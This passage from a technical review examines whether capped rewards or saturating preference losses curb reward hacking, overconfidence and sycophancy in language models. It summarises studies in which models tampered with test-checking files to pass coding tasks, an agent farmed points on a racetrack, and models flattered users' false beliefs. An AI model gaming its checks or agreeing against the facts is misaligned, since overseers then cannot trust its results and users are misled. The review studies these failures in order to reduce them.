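A cap limits N, but the limit can be very loose. If the true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible factor is e^(1/β). At β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used with their bounded reward, that is about 10^87. A developer who caps the reward but also weakens the KL penalty can therefore lose most of the protection. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models reduces the loss of true reward if the models' errors cancel out on average. Averaging wouldn't remove an error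 that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers. They propose limiting N itself, for instance by training reward models on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another.

In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-N came close to the theoretical maximum reward at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. A reinforcement learning run can thus move far from the reference model without gaining as much reward as that distance allows. This makes KL divergence a poor way to compare how hard different algorithms optimize, as Gao and colleagues had also concluded.

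The amount of preference data sets a further limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model answers as having normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation s. They prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, which limits the gain to 3.9 standard deviations. Moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 14%.

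They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward reached by best-of-N, and then by reweighting sampled answers according to the exact solution. The square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest reward. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. They didn't train a language model against any of the proxies.

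This result supports stopping at a point that depends on the data, but it doesn't favour any particular way of stopping. A cap, a larger β or ending training early could each keep the model within the distance that the comparisons justify. The formula gives only an upper limit on quality, so it rules out a continued rise but doesn't imply a fall.

### When the labels are unreliable

More comparisons help only if most of them are right. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models to write the example answers and judge the comparisons for larger ones. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. In further tests, they took the comparisons from a judge with access to the correct answers, or half from that judge and half from the small models.

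DPO did better with a smaller β when the comparisons were reliable. With unreliable comparisons, a small β made the model worse than before preference training, and only a suitably large β improved it. A β that large hardly let the model change, so it kept most of the mistakes it had learned from the example answers. Across the tasks, DPO added little or nothing when both the examples and the comparisons were unreliable.

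A finite margin or a larger β reduces the damage from wrong labels, but it also reduces what the model learns from the right ones. The model still learns the same mistakes, only less strongly, so a stopping point is a small improvement rather than a solution.

Ye and colleagues used the comparisons differently. They had the judge decide whether a model-written answer was better than the existing example, replaced up to 15% of the examples in each round, and trained a new model from scratch on the result. These models moved further from the original than the DPO models did, yet performed better. So a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself, and limiting it isn't always the best protection against bad labels.

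The pattern was similar with people who had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. DPO with a small β improved quickly and then levelled off, while DPO with a large β improved slowly.

### Rewards that are capped by design

Many coding tasks already have a saturating reward. A program gets 1, the maximum, if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If a cap were enough to prevent gaming, gaming should be rare on these tasks.

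*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and it submits its answer as code along with the file that checks that answer. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. Training rewards any pass, with a small extra reward for correct formatting. A separate check, not used in training, records whether the model really solved the puzzle.

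Two of eight models learned to game the test through reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did so in about 60% of its answers. The researchers then trained the other models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those examples happened to contain gaming. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gamed the test in more than 96% of their answers. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

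Rates this high are therefore possible under a capped reward, but not inevitable. They depend heavily on the examples the model saw earlier. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of gamed examples to between 5% and 20%, and Llama-3.2-3B's rate then reached about 80% at every share they tested.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and let them change the tests. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. Both models first tried to game the tests and mostly failed. They then turned to solving the problems for about 15 steps before returning to gaming, which succeeded and came to dominate the rest of training.

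The return to gaming depended on how often honest work paid off. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back, while the other still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The fewer that counted, the sooner gaming took over. (They call this a "correct-reward cap", but it limits the number of rewarded solutions and not the size of the reward.)

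### Ties at the cap

Saturation removes the gain from scoring above the cap, but it still rewards a cheat that reaches the cap. Suppose ordinary answers score 0, good honest answers score 3, and a cheat scores 50. The reference model cheats once in a thousand answers, and β = 0.1. The table gives the share of cheats after training, with no cap and with a cap at 3, calculated from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective.

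| Good honest answers from the reference model | Cheats, no cap | Cheats, cap at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The cap works very well in the first row because honest answers reach it too. Honest answers and cheats then earn the same reward, so training reinforces both equally and cheats stay rare. When the model can't solve a problem honestly, only cheating earns the reward, so the cap makes no difference. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that easier problems could prevent the return to gaming.

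The position of the cap matters for the same reason. With a cap at 10, the cheat would still score 7 points more than the best honest answer, and at β = 0.1 it would win in every row.

Real training can be worse than the table suggests. Some of Khalifa and colleagues' models stopped giving correct answers they had already been giving, although correct and gamed answers received the same reward. One likely reason is that a single trick works on every puzzle, whereas each puzzle needs a different honest answer. Each successful use of the trick then makes it more likely on all the other puzzles. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, so it does not account for this effect.

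Saturation has the same limit when rewards accumulate over time. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. On a racetrack, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect points instead of completing laps. A cap on total points would eventually remove the incentive to continue, but the agent could still reach the cap this way. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden measure.

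The evidence for capping rewards, including Fu and colleagues' long, stable runs, comes mostly from learned reward models whose scores have no natural upper limit. The evidence against it comes from tests where cheating earns the maximum reward. No experiment described here varies both the cap and the type of cheating.

A modified version of *Countdown-Code* could test this, since the true result is easy to check. The task would need a graded score and two deliberate flaws, one that lets a program score higher than any honest solution and one that lets it score exactly full marks. Researchers would train copies of the same model with the raw score, with the score capped at full marks, and with the raw score and a β large enough to match the capped run's KL divergence. They would repeat this on puzzles that the model can usually solve and on puzzles that it rarely can.

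If the argument about ties is right, the cap should nearly eliminate the first kind of cheat on the easier puzzles but do little about the second kind on the harder ones. The run with the larger β would show whether the cap does anything that weaker optimization does not.

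## Does saturation reduce overconfidence?

A language model is overconfident if its confidence in its answers exceeds its accuracy. Preference training is a plausible cause, because a loss that keeps widening the margin between preferred and rejected answers might train a model to strongly favor one answer whether or not it is correct. Huang and colleagues make this argument and have tested a loss that stops widening the margin.

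### Confident errors after post-training

The study compared five open models before and after post-training. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, namely supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions from two question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. The study measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. A wrong answer with a mean of at least 0.95 counted as a confident error.

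| Model | Confident errors before | After | Wrong share of confident answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Confident right answers also became more common, so the last two columns are a fairer measure of the harm. A system that accepted every answer above 95% confidence would have been wrong 3% to 4% of the time with the original models and 11% to 26% of the time with the post-trained models. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were errors.

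These errors are hard to catch afterwards. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers with some randomness, about 68% of the confident errors came back with the same wrong name, so asking several times and comparing answers helps little. They also tried five remedies that need no retraining, including prompts that invite the model to admit uncertainty. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

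Part of the rise comes from the chat format. When the models were given a bare question instead, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama-3-8B. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, since the lower counts are still 4 to 14 times those of the original models. In absolute numbers, though, removing the format eliminated about half of the rise for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The counts also vary within the paper (Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in another), so the multiples are rough.

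### Which stage adds the confident errors

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't show how much DPO contributed, so Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a public checkpoint after every training stage. Length hardly affects the comparison because the model's answers averaged about three tokens at each stage.

| After this stage | Confident errors | Share of the total rise | Wrong share of confident answers |
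|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | – | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 25% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 46% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 29% | 13% |

DPO added more confident errors than any other stage, but capping its margins would have left more than half of the rise in place, even if the cap had prevented every confident error DPO added. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference pairs, quadrupled the count. The final stage added another 231 confident errors, although its pass-or-fail reward has a ceiling.

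DPO's much larger apparent effect in a second model family, the Zephyr models built on Mistral-7B, is mostly a product of how the fine-tuned model phrased its answers. With a threshold of 0.95, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the fine-tuned model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary variation in wording pulls the average probability of a sentence below 0.95 even when the model is sure of the name in it. With a threshold of 0.80, the fine-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors and the original made 1,341.

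### A cap that depends on uncertainty

Huang and colleagues' remedy is Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO, or BDM-DPO. Its loss for a preference pair is

−log σ(min(βΔ, M)).

When βΔ is below the cap M, this is ordinary DPO. Once βΔ exceeds M, the minimum is M, which doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. Like a hinge loss and unlike IPO, it never pushes the margin back down.

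The cap is lower where the reference model is unsure how to begin its answer:

M = M₀ × exp(−γ H / log V).

H is the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the first token. It is zero when one token is certain and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. With the main settings (M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1), the cap ranges from 3.8 down to 1.4.

In practice, it moves much less. On the factual questions, the Mistral-7B chat model had an average entropy of 0.91, out of a possible 10.4, which gives a cap of about 3.5. When a pair reaches that cap, DPO's weight on it has already fallen from 0.50 to 0.03. BDM-DPO therefore removes only the last 6% or so of the push, and with β = 0.1 it does so at Δ = 35, far beyond the hinge's target of 10. If BDM-DPO helps, it must be because these small pushes would otherwise add up over many steps.

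The theory behind the method has two gaps. Huang and colleagues argue that a model without the relevant knowledge can widen Δ only by making its first token more certain, but Δ can also grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely. Δ also doesn't determine how sure the model will be about an unrelated question on PopQA, so experiments have to establish that link.

### What the cap achieved

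The longest test trained the Mistral-7B chat model for ten epochs on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Epochs | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, BDM-DPO | Reduction | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, BDM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
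| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The headline reduction of 35.3% is from epoch 8. The cap mainly prevented confident errors from increasing further. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training began, and the cap removed only 56 of these by epoch 8 and 135 by epoch 10.

DPO's accuracy also fell, which gave it more chances to be confidently wrong, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap at epoch 8. Among wrong answers alone, 19% were confident with DPO and 13% with BDM-DPO, so the cap reduced overconfidence as well as preserving knowledge. It also made the remaining errors easier to detect. Among answers above the 95% threshold, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one (AUROC) was 0.71 with the cap and 0.56 with DPO.

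The benefit is much smaller in training runs of ordinary length. Across four starting models, one epoch of BDM-DPO produced 2.4% to 10.8% fewer confident errors than one epoch of DPO, and the largest reduction was from 102 to 91. After a second epoch on the Tülu 3 fine-tuned checkpoint, the difference grew to 28.8% (132 errors with DPO, 94 with BDM-DPO), which suggests that some models benefit well before epoch 8. Qwen3-8B did not benefit. DPO barely widened its first-token gap, and the model made about 3% more confident errors with the cap than without it.

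Calibration error rose over the ten epochs from 0.279 to 0.363 with the cap, and from 0.282 to 0.410 without it. Another table in the paper lists the capped model's error as 0.361 after one epoch, which would mean it hardly changed after that. Either way, the capped model was still badly overconfident after ten epochs.

In pilot ablations on 2,000 questions, DPO made 153 confident errors, compared with 142 for a fixed cap and 138 for the default entropy-dependent cap. Other settings of the entropy-dependent cap produced between 139 and 143, so making the cap depend on uncertainty had little or no benefit over a fixed cap.

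The other ablation changed β. After one epoch, ordinary DPO made 1,701 confident errors at β = 0.05, 1,630 at β = 0.1 and 1,595 at β = 0.2. BDM-DPO made between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three. Doubling β from its usual 0.1 therefore reduced confident errors almost as much as the cap did, although the cap kept calibration error slightly lower (0.362 against 0.370) and didn't require finding the right β. Huang and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison over ten epochs, where the cap had its largest effect.

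The experiments did not include IPO or a plain hinge loss. The only other preference loss tested was SimPO, which produced 1,687 confident errors and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. SimPO has no stopping point, so its poor result isn't evidence against finite targets.

*TUR-DPO* (2026) reports better calibration than DPO, although its method has no cap. The method gives less weight to pairs with uncertain labels or unstable reasoning, and calibration improved most among the most confident answers. As with POWER-DL, the gain may come from making smaller updates on pairs with weak evidence, regardless of the margin.

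### Models that stop flagging their own errors

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) measured confidence by asking a model to check its own work. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on school math problems, one to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones and the other to prefer correct verdicts on a proposed answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Own errors flagged | Right answers wrongly flagged |
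|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Trained on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Trained on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Both copies flagged far fewer of their own errors after training, even the one trained on checking answers. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training made the models more confident. The table partly supports this, because both copies raised fewer alarms, both justified and false. But the alarms from the copy trained on checking answers were also more reliable. About 68% of them were justified, compared with 51% before training and 40% for the copy trained on solutions.

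The percentages are based on roughly 40 to 60 errors per model, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Both copies were also trained with the logistic loss for one epoch, so the experiment can't show whether a loss with a stopping point would have kept the model as likely to admit mistakes.

### Why a finite margin can still be overconfident

*Know When You're Wrong* compares three training methods on the same data. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, had already gone through reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On open questions, it was the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct.

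| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO reduced calibration error here, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that it makes models overconfident. The paper attributes the reduction to higher accuracy, but accuracy rose by 0.031 while calibration error fell by 0.046, so this can explain only about two thirds of it. Confidence also became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right.

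Preference losses are poorly suited to producing calibrated probabilities, with or without a stopping point. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to some type of question are right, and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Developers train it on pairs in which "Yes, this is correct" is preferred to "No" when the answer is right, and "No" is preferred when it is wrong. A calibrated model would say "Yes" with a probability of 70%. The table shows the probability of "Yes" that each loss leads to with β = 0.1, if the reference model gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability.

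| Loss | Best scaled margin βΔ | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.40 | 98.2% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 99.995% |

All three models are almost certain. DPO correctly fits σ(βΔ) to 70%, but recovering Δ means dividing by β = 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds by ten. The squared loss is a little less extreme than DPO, and the hinge is more extreme. BDM-DPO's cap of up to 3.8 would change nothing, because the best margin is well below it. With β = 1, DPO would give exactly 70%. In this example, the choice of β matters far more than whether the loss saturates.

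Supervised fine-tuning did best in the experiment, although its loss, −log of the probability of the correct label, is unbounded. That loss is smallest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The training data included self-evaluation questions, so fine-tuning trained the model's confidence directly. Tülu 3's fine-tuning used ordinary example answers, which may be why it had the opposite effect.

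In one application, the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions with the original model, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%, so the developer could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

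### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly in reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, an example of a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. A reward for correctness alone earns 0.60 whatever confidence the model states, so it gives no reason to be honest about a guess.

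The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several passages, with some of the needed passages removed. Calibration error was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.03 with the Brier term, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only to 0.34, so the improvement came mostly from the reward. On six other datasets, the error was 0.21 with the Brier term, compared with 0.46 for the correctness reward and 0.40 for the original model. This is an improvement, but the confidence values would still often mislead a system that relied on them for unfamiliar questions.

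Other researchers have extended the idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score as a fine-tuning loss, without reinforcement learning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adapts the combined reward for models that reason about several possible answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### The bound or the scoring rule?

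Damani and colleagues prove that, for any given answer, every proper scoring rule makes the true probability the best confidence to state, whether or not the rule is bounded. Their own reward lies between −1 and 1, but the bound matters for the choice of answer, so the reward's success does not show that bounding a reward reduces overconfidence.

The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded, and adding it to a reward for correctness can favor wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns an average of 0.5 for correctness and −0.69 from the logarithmic score, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose, and its calibration is perfect. With the Brier score, an answer given with honest confidence earns p² on average, where p is its chance of being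 right, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether a bound is sufficient or necessary. One of their rewards doubles the weight on the Brier score. It is still bounded, but an honest answer has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so on hard questions the model scores higher by giving up. Another, the Brier-log hybrid, gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty for a confident error is unbounded, but the best confidence to state is still p, and better answers always have a higher expected reward. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B on hard questions from the modified HotpotQA and on easy ones from DeepMath, a set of math problems.

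| Reward | Bounded | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | Yes | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier | Yes | 9.6% | 0% |
| Correctness and log | No | 2.0% | 0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | No | 19.2% | 33.1% |

Some models had learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A bound is neither enough to prevent this, as the doubled Brier score shows, nor strictly necessary, as the hybrid shows. A reward needs to limit how much more it penalizes a right answer than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. However, the hybrid lost accuracy on DeepMath, which the theory doesn't predict. Very large penalties may make training harder even when the incentives are right.

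Calibration depended on the scoring rule rather than on whether the reward was bounded. The bounded reward for correctness produced the most overconfident models. On BigMath, another set of math problems, both the bounded Brier reward and the unbounded hybrid produced well-calibrated models. The order was similar across other datasets and models, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers.

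These rewards don't replace BDM-DPO in every setting, because they need a way to check whether an answer is right, which preference data usually lacks. They also train a model's stated confidence, whereas Huang and colleagues measured token probabilities, and the two can differ. After a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the answer's tokens may have probabilities near 1 even though the model's stated confidence of 60% is accurate.

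Researchers could isolate the effect of a finite margin by training copies of Tülu 3's fine-tuned checkpoint on the same pairs for one to three epochs, using DPO, IPO, a hinge loss and DPO with a fixed cap. They would choose β for each so that all the copies end at the same KL divergence, then compare confident errors at equal accuracy. If DPO produced fewer confident errors with the cap than without it, that would be evidence that stopping at a finite margin reduces overconfidence. The existing results don't separate this effect from that of a larger β.

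The hybrid reward allows a similar test of the bound. Limiting stated confidence to 99% caps the penalty at about 3.6, and loosening the limit to 99.99% raises the cap to 8.2 without changing the scoring rule below the limit. If calibration is equally good with both limits but accuracy is worse with the looser one, the bound helps by stabilizing training, not by reducing overconfidence.

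## Does saturation reduce sycophancy?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, for example by confirming a wrong calculation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions: the user signals a belief, preference or self-image, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less truthful, critical or complete. Warmth alone doesn't count, and neither does changing an answer because the user offered better evidence.

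If raters like answers that agree with the user, an objective that rewards what they like without limit might keep making a model more sycophantic. Whether capping the reward would help depends on which answers score higher and how their scores are spread.

### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. The analysis starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which weights each answer by e^(r/β). The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so it grows with optimization pressure.

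Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their main theorem is

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/β), and both the average and the covariance are over the reference model's answers. If p is the reference model's rate of agreement, the covariance equals

p (1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct),

where m_agree and m_correct are the averages of e^(r/β) among the answers that agree and the answers that correct the user. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when m_agree is larger. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when the reference model almost never agrees wrongly, unless the pressure is strong.

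When β is very large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately Cov(A, r) / β. Even very weak pressure therefore increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average. Unlike ordinary over-optimization, this kind of sycophancy has no early period of improvement.

The higher average score comes from the raters. If they follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 20% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.24, so weak pressure would reduce sycophancy.

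### What a cap on the reward does

Suppose the reference model wrongly agrees with the user 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 2 points and every correction 1. The table shows how often the model agrees after training, according to the exact solution.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 54% | 90% |
| Cap at 1.5 | 41% | 66% |
| Cap at 1 | 30% | 30% |

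The cap at 1 removes the whole increase because honest answers already reach it. The cap at 1.5 only halves the advantage of agreeing, and stronger pressure offsets that. With only these two scores, no cap can bring the rate below the original 30%, because a cap can at best make the two scores equal.

In best-of-N selection, where only the order of the scores matters, the cap at 1.5 has no effect. With four samples, the user gets an agreeing answer 76% of the time with or without that cap. With the cap at 1 and ties broken at random, the rate is 30%.

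Scores in practice vary within each group, and a cap can then make sycophancy worse. Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers agree wrongly and score 2, 60% are plain corrections that score 1, and 10% are excellent corrections that score 3. With β = 1, training produces these shares:

| Reward | Wrong agreement | Plain corrections | Excellent corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 38% | 28% | 34% |
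| Cap at 2 | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Cap at 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Agreement penalty | 30% | 31% | 39% |

The cap at 2 increases wrong agreement from 38% to 48% because it removes the advantage of the excellent corrections. A cap can also make training reduce agreement instead of increasing it. Shapira and colleagues show that rare, very high scores can determine whether agreement rises or falls, and a cap removes those scores. If 5% of agreeing answers score 10, the other agreeing answers score 0 and every correction scores 1, training at β = 1 raises agreement from 30% to 99% without a cap, but lowers it to 15% with a cap at 1.

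The last row of the table uses the remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, where

λ = β log(m_agree / m_correct),

or zero if this is negative. In the example λ is 0.35. They prove that the result is the closest policy, in KL divergence, to the uncorrected optimum among those that agree no more often than the reference model. The penalty leaves the score differences among corrections unchanged, so training still favours the excellent ones. A cap low enough to hold agreement at 30% removes that preference as well.

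The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy that the reference model already has. It also requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and to detect agreement reliably, and a model might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all such prompts, which prevents an increase in sycophancy only on average. They didn't test either version. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

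### How often the reward favours agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions that also included a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

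The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the proportion was similar for all three reward models. Style may explain some of the gap, because the instruction to support the user could also have made answers more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment.

They then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before. None of these tests used a capped reward.

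On most prompts, then, the reward pushed against sycophancy, and a cap would weaken that push too. Suppose agreement has a 1-point advantage on 35% of prompts and correction has the same advantage on the other 65%, and the model again starts out agreeing wrongly 30% of the time. Without a cap, training changes that average rate to 28% at β = 1 and 33% at β = 1/3. A cap at the lower of the two scores keeps it at 30%, which is slightly worse than no cap under moderate pressure (β = 1) and slightly better under strong pressure (β = 1/3). The net effect in practice depends on the size of the reward gaps on each kind of prompt.

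### Saturating the loss

A preference loss with a finite target limits how far biased labels can move the model, but doesn't change which way they move it. Suppose again that the reference model, choosing between one agreeing answer and one correction, wrongly agrees 30% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model agrees at the margin each loss leads to, first when 60% of raters prefer agreement and then when the dataset contains a single vote for agreement.

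| Loss | 60% of raters, β = 1 | 60% of raters, β = 0.1 | Single vote, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 39% | 96% | 100% |
| Squared (IPO) | 34% | 76% | 54% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 54% | 99.99% | at least 54% |

The squared loss produces the least sycophancy in every column, though in the last one it ties with the hinge's minimum. The hinge produces more sycophancy than DPO when raters are only mildly biased, because it doesn't account for how strong the preference is. All three losses make the model more sycophantic, and in the middle column, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 increases sycophancy more than any change of loss does.

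No published experiment appears to compare the sycophancy of models trained with saturating and non-saturating losses at the same distance from the reference model. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used several preference losses to train the same checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. They then asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, challenged its answer in 11 ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one.

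| Training | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.5% |
| Further fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |

The IPO result doesn't support a finite target, but it isn't a fair test of one either. DPO used β = 5 and IPO used β = 0.1, so the two models probably moved different distances from the checkpoint. About 27% of the IPO model's second answers contained no readable choice, compared with 6% for DPO. Blank and colleagues also cite a different method abbreviated IPO, so there is some doubt about which loss they used.

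Their main finding concerns the preference pairs, half of which used a large model, Qwen3-32B, for every chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, for every rejected answer. When challenged, the large model switched to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. A model trained on these pairs alone switched 38.1% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced this to 0.6%. The swap is not a remedy, because accuracy on the full question set fell to 39%, from 56% before DPO. In the complete preference dataset, chosen answers agreed with the user about as rarely as rejected ones did (5.9% and 6.4%), so the trained model apparently picked up the difference between the large and small models from thousands of ordinary answers.

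This kind of sycophancy would be hard to remove by stopping sooner, because it grew roughly in step with how well the model learned the preferences. It rose from 14.3% after 10,000 pairs to 33.0% after 100,000. A smaller margin might therefore reduce both the sycophancy and the intended learning.

Success on the training pairs can also be a poor predictor of sycophancy elsewhere. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-8B to endorse users' actions about as often as people do. The training statistics showed that the model had learned the pairs, but it still didn't match the human rate on open-ended advice questions. A rule that stops training once the margin on those pairs is large enough would have missed this failure.

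Researchers could run the comparison proposed for overconfidence (DPO, IPO, a hinge loss and DPO with a fixed cap, at equal KL divergence) on the OLMo checkpoint and pairs. They would also match the models on accuracy in ranking held-out pairs and repeat each run with several random seeds. The evaluation should include both users who are right and users who are wrong, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score. If sycophancy were the same for all the losses at a given KL divergence and accuracy, the stopping point would have no benefit beyond limiting how far the model moves.

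### Sycophancy before preference training

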